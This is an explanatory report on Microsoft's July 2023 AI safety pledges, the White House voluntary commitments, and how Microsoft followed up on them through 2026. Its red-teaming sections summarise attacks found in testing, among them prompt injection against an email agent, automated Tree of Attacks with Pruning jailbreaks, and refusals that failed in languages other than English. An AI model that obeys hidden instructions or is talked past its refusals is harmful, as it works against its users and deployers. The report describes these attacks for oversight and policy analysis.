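# Microsoft's July 2023 AI Safety Pledges and the White House Voluntary Commitments

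## What Microsoft endorsed and what it added in July 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven American companies promised the Biden White House that they would test, secure and label their most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their eight voluntary promises are known as the White House commitments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed all eight that day in a short blog post, which linked to a longer Microsoft paper (the July document) with fourteen numbered pledges. Some of these pledges repeat the White House commitments in Microsoft's own words. Others go further, including three that promise support for new government rules, which Microsoft could give without changing its products.

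Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the administration wanted something in place while it worked on an executive order and legislation. Its main concern was foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that companies use to build many different products. The best known was GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT. In May the president and vice president had met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Governing AI*, Microsoft's May 2023 blueprint for regulation, records some promises the company had already made after a White House meeting that spring, so not everything in the July document was new.

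### The White House agreement

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. Shortened to a line each, the companies promised to:

1. Red-team their models, with their own staff and with outside experts. Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm.
2. Share information with governments and other companies about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
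3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for instance through bug bounties.
5. Help users tell when audio or images come from AI, through watermarks or data about origin.
6. Publish the capabilities, limits and appropriate uses of each significant new model.
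7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build advanced AI for problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

Some of the commitments are more specific than others. Under the third, a company must limit access to the model weights to people who need it for their jobs, and must run a programme to detect insider threats. An outsider with enough access could check whether it does. Under the seventh, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company could claim to have done.

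The commitments assign no one to check compliance and set no penalties. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023), an Associated Press story, notes that some of the commitments call for outside oversight without detailing who will audit the technology or hold the companies to account. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the lack of any monitoring mechanism a key design flaw. It also points out that only the sixth commitment requires a company to publish anything about its conduct, so a company could keep the other seven and leave no public record of doing so.

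One possible legal backstop is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* notes that a company that breaks a public promise may face action from the FTC, which has treated some broken promises as unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC would probably struggle to show a breach of commitments as loosely worded as the seventh.

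The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The text doesn't specify whose regulations count or who decides when that condition is met. It also allows individual companies to make further commitments, as Microsoft did.

### Which models the commitments covered

A scope clause near the top of the text says that where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Five of the eight commitments (red teaming, weight security, flaw reporting, labelling and public reports) refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope", so those five covered no product on the market on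 the day of the announcement. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed this out in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Fist added that systems narrower than GPT-4 also seemed to fall outside the scope, however risky they might be in their own field.

The clause changed within two months. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies that signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. (Apple followed in July 2024.) The text for this round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares a new model with the signing company's own most advanced model. The likely reason is that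 a company well behind OpenAI could have signed the July text and had no obligations under those five commitments until it overtook GPT-4.

The difference between the two clauses was large for Microsoft because its strongest AI products ran on OpenAI's models. It sold access to those models through its Azure OpenAI Service and used GPT-4 in Bing Chat. Microsoft's paper for the UK AI Safety Summit, *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (October 2023), describes OpenAI as the provider of Microsoft's frontier models and recommends reading the two companies' submissions together. Under the July clause, the five model-specific commitments did not cover Microsoft products built on GPT-4. The next model to fall under them would most likely come from OpenAI, which had signed for itself, and Microsoft's part would begin when it put that model into its own services.

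The September clause would set the threshold at Microsoft's own best model, so a new Microsoft model far weaker than GPT-4 would be covered if it beat the company's previous best. Read literally, the clause might even cover OpenAI models that Microsoft distributes, since they were stronger than anything Microsoft had trained.

It is unclear whether the September wording bound the original seven. Wang and colleagues describe it as a change to the scope of the commitments in general. Microsoft seems to have kept to the July reading. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on the day of the second round, Smith (2023) said that the commitments target models more capable than released systems like GPT-4, and cited the July text.

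### Smith's post and the July document

News coverage tended to run the post and the document together, but they differ a good deal. In Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (21 July 2023), Smith gives one paragraph to what Microsoft was adding. The paragraph names four things:

- support for a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a planned public pool of computing for academic researchers
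- a national registry of high-risk AI systems
- broad use of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary US government guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks
- cybersecurity practices suited to AI

Neither licensing nor customer checks appear in the post's running text. O'Brien and Miller nevertheless quoted the post as backing a "licensing regime for highly capable models", a phrase they may have taken from the accompanying chart of commitments.

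The details are in Microsoft's July document, *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation* (Microsoft, 2023). The PDF linked from the post is dated 19 July, but Smith's testimony and the October paper both cite a file dated 21 July. The table below follows the 19 July text.

Microsoft's document first summarizes the fourteen pledges under three headings (building safe systems, securing highly capable models, and increasing trustworthiness), then covers each in more detail. "Highly capable model" is Microsoft's term for the few most advanced foundation models. The company set no numerical threshold for the term, leaving that to a future regulator.

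Microsoft has more than once separated its White House commitments from its own additions. The October paper marks the additions in blue. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), published the same month, counts several kinds of work towards the White House commitments, including testing by its AI Red Team (an internal group separate from the product teams), image labelling and research grants. When Microsoft issued the first annual report in 2024, it described the report as a step beyond those commitments. That report and licensing, together with the four items in Smith's post, make six additions. Microsoft (2023) ran a news item on 27 July headlined "6 additional commitments to expand responsible AI". These are quite possibly the same six, though customer checks have no White House counterpart either.

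The middle column of the table is based on a comparison of the two texts, with the White House commitments numbered as in the list above.

| Microsoft's pledge | Restates or adds? | What Microsoft promises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team and measure its AI systems; use independent testers for high-risk ones | Restates no. 1, and extends it to high-risk products | Continue testing; act on independence |
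| 2. Join a forum of leading developers to write evaluation standards | Restates no. 2 | Act |
| 3. Deploy tools that show the origin of AI-made images, audio and video | Restates no. 5 | Act |
| 4. Implement the NIST framework and attest to this to customers | Adds | Act |
| 5. Apply layered safety practices to high-risk models and applications | Adds | Act |
| 6. Find and reduce cybersecurity risks in its AI products | Restates nos. 3 and 4 in part; adds the rest | Act, and continue existing controls |
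| 7. Take part in an exchange of information on threats to highly capable models | Restates no. 2 | Act |
| 8. Back a licensing regime for highly capable models | Adds | Support a law |
| 9. Back "know your customer" checks for AI services | Adds | Support a law |
| 10. Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and document what systems can and cannot do | Restates no. 6 in part; adds the notice to users | Continue |
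| 11. Spend more on giving academics access to foundation models | Builds on no. 7 | Act |
| 12. Explore joining a pilot of the National AI Research Resource | Adds | Act |
| 13. Publish an annual transparency report | Adds | Act |
| 14. Back a national registry of high-risk AI systems | Adds | Support a law |

A licensing regime (row 8) requires developers or data centres to get a regulator's permission to train or run certain models. "Know your customer", or KYC (row 9), is a duty, borrowed from banking, to verify who customers are and watch for suspicious use. Microsoft's annual report (row 13) covers how the company governs AI as a whole, while the reports in the sixth White House commitment each cover one model. The NIST pledge (row 4) commits Microsoft to a framework that the White House text mentions only as an example of a standard companies might share. The eighth White House commitment,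 on society's greatest challenges, has no counterpart among the fourteen, though Smith's endorsement covered it.

The longer explanations matter because they can expand or narrow a pledge. The fifth looks like a general statement of good intentions until its explanation, where Microsoft promises to write a safety plan before it starts training any highly capable model, and to fit "safety brakes" to any system in which such a model controls critical infrastructure, so that people can shut it off. These are definite commitments, but they apply only if Microsoft builds such models or systems. Under the third, Microsoft would sign images from Bing Image Creator and Microsoft Designer using C2PA, a technical standard for attaching signed information about origin to images, audio and video. It expected to finish the engineering by the end of 2023.

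The seventh pledge, by contrast, is weaker in the explanation than in the summary. The summary says Microsoft "will participate" in an exchange of threat information, but the explanation says only that the company is "supportive of exploring" ways to set one up. The second pledge falls somewhere in between. Microsoft, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to work with the government to find or create a forum for evaluation standards, and to update the White House at the end of 2023. Five days after the announcement, the four companies launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices.

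The July document also addresses the gap left by the scope clause. Microsoft promises outside testers for highly capable models that it "may train itself in the future", but for OpenAI's models it will mostly pass on OpenAI's own test results and documentation. It also promises independent testing for high-risk products, whichever model they run on. This goes further than the White House text and covers products that Microsoft was already selling, but Microsoft itself decides which systems count as high-risk.

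### First reactions

James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, was the best-known sceptic. O'Brien and Miller quoted a statement in which Steyer said history suggests that "many tech companies do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". Steyer was referring to pledges to support strong regulation as well as pledges of good conduct, so the criticism also applies to the licensing, KYC and registry pledges. Steyer based it on the industry's general record and offered no evidence about Microsoft in particular.

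Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, called the commitments "a valuable first step" that must lead to binding regulations. The companies had promised to release model weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks. Scharre called this "a gaping hole" because anyone who has the weights can strip out a model's safeguards. Meta had released its Llama 2 model the week before, and an uncensored variant was online within a day. In the same CNAS commentary, Fist thought it meaningful that the seven signatories included most of the companies able to build frontier models, but wanted a way for them to prove they had kept their promises.

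Others welcomed the news with a similar reservation. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, strongly supported the commitments in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and hoped that binding rules would follow. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the signatory Inflection and later of Microsoft's own AI division, called the announcement a "small but positive first step", according to VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a licensing bill, said at a hearing that month that many of the commitments were not enforceable, as Gibson Dunn's *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation* records. Hardly anyone in this group objected to what the companies had promised, but they disagreed about how much the promises were worth without a law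 behind them.

### After the change of administration

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The White House commitments were separate from that order, and Wang and colleagues wrote later that year that the companies' commitments "were not undone". That fits the text of the commitments, which ties their duration to future regulation and does not mention who holds office.

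In practice the change probably weakened them. In July 2023 the Biden administration had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, which was the closest the agreement came to supervision. The text did not assign that task to any agency that would outlast the administration, so the commitments now depended on each company's willingness to keep following them and reporting on it. Microsoft did keep reporting, and published its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) under the new administration, as its thirteenth pledge required.

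## Red teaming and safety testing

Pledge 1 of the July document sets its strictest requirements for new, highly capable models that Microsoft trains itself. Microsoft promised that at least one outside expert would red-team each of these models before release, that the tests would cover dangerous capabilities, and that it would share summarized results with "key stakeholders".

Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid.

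For OpenAI models, Microsoft promised only to refer Azure customers to OpenAI's own results. This requires very little, since Microsoft could keep the promise with a link, and it does not ensure that OpenAI publishes any results. For high-risk applications, an internal team is enough if it sits outside the product team. Only the promise about Microsoft's own models requires people from outside the company. That promise required little of Microsoft in July 2023, when it relied on OpenAI for its most advanced models.

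Microsoft also kept control over who sees the results. A private briefing for a few large customers would count as sharing a summary with key stakeholders, so the lack of a published summary doesn't by itself show that Microsoft broke its promise.

### The AI Red Team and high-risk products

Microsoft relies mainly on its AI Red Team for independent testing of applications. In its October 2023 progress post, Microsoft said it had added people to the team and developed more internal guidance on testing. Its one example was Bing Image Creator, which the AI Red Team tested with specialists from across the company, building on OpenAI's red teaming of its new image model, DALL-E 3. This division of labour seems sensible, since each company tested what it knew. The post contains no findings from the tests.

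According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), its red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, 1.5 times as many as the year before, which implies about 70 in 2024. Microsoft doesn't explain how large an operation is, so the count is only a rough guide to how much testing took place.

It is harder to tell whether the team reaches every high-risk product. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme reviews AI that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. These criteria are probably the company's closest equivalent to a working definition of "high-risk". The programme received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, several times the number of red team operations in 2025. The two periods only partly overlap, and one operation may cover several products, but most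 of these cases seem not to have had their own AI Red Team operation. That would break the pledge only if Microsoft considers them high-risk and no other independent tester examined them, and the published figures don't show whether either is true.

One case study in the 2026 report covers Copilot Cowork, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) that can send emails and manage calendars for office workers. The AI Red Team helped the Sensitive Uses reviewers identify its main risks, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. The product team then ran its own evaluations. Pledge 1 allows this because it leaves systematic measurement to product teams and commits Microsoft to independence only in red teaming. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks but gives no numbers or baseline.

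More than 250 licensed clinicians and members of the public evaluated Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's own records. That is substantial outside scrutiny, but the clinicians judged clarity, tone, helpfulness and overall safety rather than trying to make the system fail. Microsoft attributes the "targeted red-teaming exercises" to the product's own team and doesn't mention whether independent testers took part. The omission is surprising because a health assistant is one of Microsoft's clearest examples of a high-risk application.

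### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft had a further safeguard for OpenAI's models that it did not include in pledge 1. In its October 2023 paper for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review, partly to discover what the model could do, before a model's first release or its deployment in a product. They set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them for GPT-4. Microsoft was still building its capacity for external testing in the same period, so the board mattered more than it might have later.

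Several press accounts say that Microsoft bypassed the board. The earliest is a June 2024 New York Times story, republished by the NZ Herald. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the newspaper that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

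Later accounts agree. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's book, claims that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell OpenAI's board. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quotes a 2026 New Yorker investigation in which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz report that an OpenAI employee asked Tasha McCauley, then a director, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told them that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

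Microsoft disputed the story in 2024. Its spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Madhyamam, a regional Indian news outlet, reports that Microsoft later confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

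If Madhyamam is right, Shaw's denial was wrong about the model. But confirming which model was used would not show that the test lacked approval. The accusers also all seem to rely on people who were at OpenAI, so their accounts may not be independent. Shaw's point about early 2023 concerns a later release, so it doesn't answer the charge. On balance, Microsoft seems likely to have run the test without completing the joint review.

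The India tests took place before the July 2023 pledges and so could not have broken them. They are still relevant because most of what Microsoft promised in pledge 1 depends on internal review, and in this case Microsoft apparently put a product launch ahead of internal review. The public did not learn of this for more than a year.

### Outside tests of Microsoft's own models

The promise to involve outside experts became more important once Microsoft was training large models itself. One of these is MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that the company's AI division, Microsoft AI, built from scratch and released to selected customers in June 2026. The public preview followed in August, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026).

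Microsoft never set a threshold for "highly capable", so it is arguable whether the promise covers this model. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report, introduces it as "a powerful reasoning model" and compares it with two models from Anthropic. Human raters preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of comparisons and preferred Sonnet's in 45%. Against the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, they preferred its answers in 43% and Opus's in 52%. The model would clearly have counted as highly capable in July 2023, when GPT-4 was at the frontier. Microsoft could reply that in 2026 it was a medium-sized model and not among the few most advanced. That reading fits poorly with a pledge about future models, and it would let the company train ever stronger models with no obligation to have them tested externally, as long as its competitors stayed ahead.

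Microsoft AI reports that the AI Red Team and "third-party vendors" each tested the model independently of the division's own testers. It doesn't name the vendors or say how many tests they ran. Both groups concentrated on areas where fixed test sets are weak: automated attacks, misuse for coding and hacking, psychological harm, and languages other than English.

These tests found that the model was vulnerable to an automated method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting a harmful request and drops the versions that aren't working. The model also produced content in response to requests in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to give in English. Microsoft AI used both findings to create new training data. It reports a "large reduction" in the first weakness, without giving a figure, and says it closed a significant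 part of the language gap.

Under Pledge 1, outside tests are supposed to cover dangerous capabilities, but Microsoft AI writes that structured evaluations of these were "out of scope for this release" and gives no reason in that passage. The division did measure how the model handles requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reports some of its largest gains over Sonnet 4.6 in that category. But a refusal test shows only whether the model declines a harmful request, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much the model could help someone who got past the refusals. Some attackers would get past them. In the division's own tests, 26.8% of the most adaptive attacks succeeded, compared with 4.4% of simple ones. The rates for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were similar, so the problem isn't specific to Microsoft, but refusals are still weak evidence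 of safety against a determined attacker.

Agentic use is another gap in the testing. In the 2026 transparency report, Microsoft lists "agentic risks" among the main risks that developers identified for MAI-Thinking-1. The division's internal red team ran more than 2,170 attack scenarios, each lasting five to ten turns of conversation, but left tool use by agents out of scope. The vendors' listed areas don't include it either. This omission is odd because Microsoft trained the model heavily on coding tasks that involve using tools. Microsoft does warn customers on the model's Foundry catalogue page, *MAI-Thinking-1*, that it has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous work on untrusted content.

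Some of this may have changed before August. Microsoft mentions "broader testing" between the private and public previews, without describing what it covered.

The company went further than it had promised in sharing results. The technical report is public and includes the main findings and the limits of the tests. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* has no test results and refers readers to the report. The report is weaker as a summary because it combines the vendors' findings with the AI Red Team's, so readers can't tell how much the vendors contributed.

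Microsoft AI used automated judges to score MAI-Thinking-1's safety and its willingness to answer harmless questions. But according to the 2026 transparency report, Microsoft's own Sociotechnical Alignment Center, a research group that studies how to evaluate AI, has found significant problems with common red-teaming metrics and with using one AI system to grade another. The scores may still be accurate, but small differences between models probably don't mean much.

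Microsoft tested its image generators more narrowly. For MAI-Image-1, released in autumn 2025, developers began with the raw model, added filters, ran internal attack datasets, used a public benchmarking platform and finished with a child safety review. For MAI-Image-2, they also reviewed more than 2,000 generated images by hand. The public benchmark is the only outside element in this account, and it doesn't involve an expert trying to break the model. But few people would call an image generator "highly capable" in the sense of pledge 1, so the outside-expert promise probably didn't apply.

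### Firms and government institutes

Microsoft had more outside help available than its account of MAI-Thinking-1 suggests. Over the year covered by the 2026 report, it worked with ten firms that specialize in general AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government research institutes that have expertise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Dangerous-capability testing requires such expertise, but Microsoft doesn't say which models each organization worked on. They may have tested OpenAI models, Microsoft's products or something else.

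Two of Microsoft's arrangements with governments date from May 2026: a memorandum of understanding with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, and a collaboration agreement with its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. Microsoft says the agreements let evaluators with national security expertise examine how its models and systems behave under difficult conditions, including attempts to bypass safeguards, and tell the company what to fix. Government evaluators could be especially useful because they may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a commercial testing firm does not.

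Microsoft's description of the agreements includes no duty to submit each new model before release and no promise to publish the evaluators' findings. The agreements came shortly before the June release of MAI-Thinking-1, which may be why the division credits neither institute in its account of the red teaming. The next large Microsoft model will be a better test of whether the agreements lead to the dangerous-capability testing that pledge 1 calls for.

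Microsoft is also setting up an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents to bring in researchers and regional specialists. The alliance could help with language gaps like those testers found in MAI-Thinking-1.

### Safety plans and safety brakes

Pledge 5 concerns what Microsoft does before and after testing. The safety plan for a highly capable model must set out the protections Microsoft will use throughout training. Writing the plan before training starts matters because some protections are difficult to add later. For example, the developers of the MAI-Image models filtered explicit violence and child abuse imagery out of the training data to make the models less likely to learn to produce it.

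Microsoft did not promise to publish these plans or show them to anyone. The red teaming of MAI-Thinking-1 ran through the early, middle and late stages of development, which is consistent with having a plan but doesn't show that one existed before the first training run. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Microsoft kept this part of the pledge.

The nearest public substitute is the Frontier Governance Framework, which Microsoft first published in February 2025. It describes how the company tracks, assesses and reduces the risk from advanced AI capabilities that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. The framework is a standing policy for all models with such capabilities, whereas pledge 5 calls for a plan for each model. It still makes the pledge more concrete by giving developers a common set of risks to plan for. Microsoft has since rewritten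 its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for its AI teams, so that teams following the rules for frontier models also meet the framework's expectations.

Microsoft revised the framework in early 2026. The new version explains how the company tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control (an AI system acting beyond people's ability to direct or stop it), and discloses more about red teaming and the use of outside evaluators. In its transparency report, Microsoft says the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy", but also says it updated the framework to address loss of control, which sounds more like a new area of work. Both statements could be true if Microsoft was already tracking this risk without saying so.

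It is unclear how the framework fits with the release of MAI-Thinking-1. A company with a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities might be expected to run structured evaluations of them on a major new model. Microsoft may have screened the model more lightly and judged it too weak to need those evaluations. If so, publishing that judgement would have answered the most serious question about its compliance with pledge 1.

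For high-risk applications, pledge 5 also includes continued monitoring after release and quick repair of known faults. An incident in the 2026 report shows the value and limits of such monitoring. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log that customers rely on. Microsoft's own monitoring had not caught the problem first, but a separate logging system had captured the activity. Microsoft used that system to search more than 90 million records, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault.

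The "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure include an off switch for people, but the system itself must also be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or shut down if it starts to misbehave. None of the products in the 2026 report's case studies controls infrastructure, so this promise may not have applied yet. Microsoft has built related controls for ordinary agents. For example, administrators can block or delete an agent, and customers can require a person's approval before it does something irreversible.

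The pledge requires safety brakes only in systems that Microsoft itself builds. It would not require them when a customer connects a model from Microsoft's catalogue to a power station or a water supply, which may be the more likely case. On the catalogue page for MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft tells customers not to use the model as the sole basis for safety-critical decisions, and makes whoever connects it to other tools responsible for securing them.

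## Licensing, customer checks and a public registry

Pledges 8, 9 and 14 commit Microsoft to support laws that would bind the whole industry. Microsoft keeps these pledges if it argues for such laws when it has the chance, whether or not Congress passes them. In 2023 it did so repeatedly and in some detail. But by May 2025 Smith was warning a Senate committee about very similar requirements.

### The licensing proposal

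Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), the blueprint of 25 May, gives the fullest account of the plan. The week before, Altman had asked Congress for a licensing regime covering the most advanced models. Microsoft endorsed his request and backed a new regulator to run the regime. It argued mainly that developers could not reliably predict what these models would do. Microsoft wrote that even after heavy testing, it had sometimes discovered the limits of a model's abilities only by releasing it to some users. It also expected some developers to underestimate the dangers and others to use AI as a weapon.

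The regulator would first decide which models needed a licence. It could set the threshold by the computing power used in training, which is fairly easy to measure. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so such a limit goes out of date. A threshold based on what a model can do would last longer but be much harder to define. In May Microsoft suggested starting with computing power and moving to capability "in short order". The July document mentions both options but doesn't propose that order.

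Data centres that train or run these models would need licences too, much as telecoms networks do. Their operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly help enforce export controls. Microsoft considered data centres a good place to apply the rules because advanced models depend on large, specialized sites. It gave the example of a supercomputer in Iowa that it had built for OpenAI, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips. The models are much harder to track, since anyone with access to the weights can easily move them to another country.

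### One training run under the plan

Imagine that a developer called Northlake wants to train a model above the threshold. It rents computers from a cloud company called Harbour, which has a data-centre licence. Both companies are invented, but the steps follow Microsoft's July document:

1. Northlake notifies the regulator before the training run starts.
2. It assesses the risks, looking especially for dangerous abilities and unexpected breakthroughs.
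3. Its own staff and outside experts test the model at several checkpoints before release.
4. Harbour protects the model from attackers and shares information about threats with Northlake and the regulator. Its customer checks help to confirm that Northlake has the right licences.
5. Northlake releases the model under controls that depend on the risks it found and on how well users and regulators could manage them. It might, for example, begin with a small group of approved customers.
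6. Monitoring continues after release, to check that the safeguards work and that people remain in control.

Microsoft also suggested that data centres might report any use of computing heavy enough to be a large training run. If Northlake had skipped the first step, the regulator could still find out from Harbour.

The plan is unclear about when the regulator could refuse permission. The blueprint's text refers to a licence "to develop or deploy" a highly capable model, which suggests that Northlake might need permission before training. But in its diagram of the proposed rules, developers meet safety requirements before release and then obtain a licence for deployment. On that reading, Northlake would only have to give notice of the training run. The difference matters because a thief could copy a dangerous model before anyone had applied to release it. The July document doesn't clarify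 this or specify how much notice a developer must give or what test result would keep a model off the market.

### Knowing the cloud, the customer and the content

Pledge 9 would extend the banks' KYC duty to AI in three ways, which Microsoft called "KY3C":

- **Cloud:** the developer of a powerful model checks the data centre. In his September 2023 testimony, Smith said developers would have to use licensed infrastructure.
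- **Customer:** a company that provides access to a powerful model checks who is using it, at least for sensitive uses.
- **Content:** the public can tell, from a label or other mark, when AI has made a video or recording.

Microsoft did not settle which company should check the customer. Suppose a bank buys a fraud-detection tool from a small software firm, which built it on an OpenAI model running in Microsoft's cloud. Under pledge 9, the company with the direct relationship does the checking, so the small firm would check the bank. Under pledge 8, in the same document, the cloud operator does it in certain sensitive cases. In his September version, Smith begins with the cloud operator and adds that developers and the operators of highly sensitive applications might also have to check customers.

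None of these answers is obviously right. The small firm knows the bank but may not have the staff to investigate it, and Microsoft, which has the staff, may know only the small firm. The July document concedes that the details need more thought, especially who should collect and keep the customer data. Smith also told the senators that the rules would have to balance security against privacy and freedom of expression.

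Smith noted that leading cloud companies already look for signs of abuse, disable attackers' accounts and screen new accounts for fraud. A KYC law would therefore turn some of Microsoft's existing security work into a legal duty. A smaller competitor might have to build such a system from scratch.

### The registry and its Amsterdam model

Under pledge 14, the federal government would run a public website listing high-risk AI systems. Each entry would explain where and how an organization uses the system, and what the organization has done to protect people's safety and rights. Microsoft wanted entries that people without technical training could understand. It offered to help the government design a template and then share it with customers who deploy high-risk systems.

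The model for the registry was Amsterdam's Algorithm Register, in which the city explains how it uses AI. Several other European cities had adopted the same transparency standard. A city can list its own systems without anyone else's cooperation, but a government would probably have to compel private companies to take part in a national registry. Microsoft did not say whether registration should be compulsory, whether a system's developer or user should register it, or which systems count as high-risk.

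US federal agencies already publish inventories of their own AI uses, much as Amsterdam does. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further and provides for a public database of high-risk systems, including private companies' products. Microsoft could also have started its own register without waiting for a law. In pledge 6 it promised to keep an internal inventory of its AI systems, but it did not promise to publish it.

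A registry may also achieve less than its supporters hope. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, testified alongside Smith in September 2023 that transparency "does not produce accountability on its own", according to the official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). For example, someone who learns from the registry that a landlord screens tenants with AI still needs a legal right to challenge the result.

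### Making the case in 2023

The September hearing was Microsoft's best opportunity to act on these pledges. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had just published a framework for AI legislation that proposed an independent oversight body. GeekWire's *Microsoft president Brad Smith supports plan for AI safety brakes* reports that the framework would require companies developing AI for high-risk uses to register and obtain a licence. Blumenthal hoped to have a law by the end of the year.

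Smith strongly supported the framework. He called licensing "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios and compared it with the rule that people need a licence to drive. He said a developer could not make its model available "until you pass through that gate". KUOW's *Microsoft president asks Congress for AI regulation* reports that he also compared licensing with the safety certificate Boeing needs before it can sell a new aircraft.

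Smith went further than pledge 8, which covers models and data centres, by telling the senators that the highest-risk applications should need a licence too. In May, Microsoft had argued that existing law could deal with many applications, such as a bank's use of AI in mortgage decisions. Smith still wanted other agencies to keep their roles, so the new regulator would not take over drug approvals from the Food and Drug Administration, for instance.

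The following month, in its paper for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft called for a "globally coordinated licensing regime". Smith had already told the senators that he wanted an AI system judged safe in one country to qualify as safe in others, just as international aviation standards let an aircraft fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. This could spread good safety practice, and it would spare a company with customers around the world much duplicate testing.

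These statements are specific, public and consistent, so Microsoft clearly kept pledge 8 in 2023. It argued for customer checks in the same testimony. It said less in support of the registry, mainly in the blueprint and the July document.

### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Critics of licensing worried that it would help companies already ahead. Getting a licence takes money and time, which Microsoft could spare more easily than a start-up. Microsoft also rents out data centres, so a rule requiring developers to use licensed ones could bring it business. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in July 2023 that strict licensing of models would concentrate power in a few hands.

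William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, raised a related concern at the September hearing. He wanted AI tools to be available to everyone, "not concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms". He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need licensing. But he said that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development, which casts doubt on Microsoft's plan to enforce the rules through data centres. If developers can train similar models abroad, an American licence won't stop them. Nvidia had its own interest here, as it sells chips to many AI companies.

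Microsoft's main answer was that the rules would cover only a "small number" of very advanced models. It added that developers and power-grid operators, as well as giant cloud companies, could build their own licensed data centres, and that developers who preferred to rent would have several suppliers to choose from.

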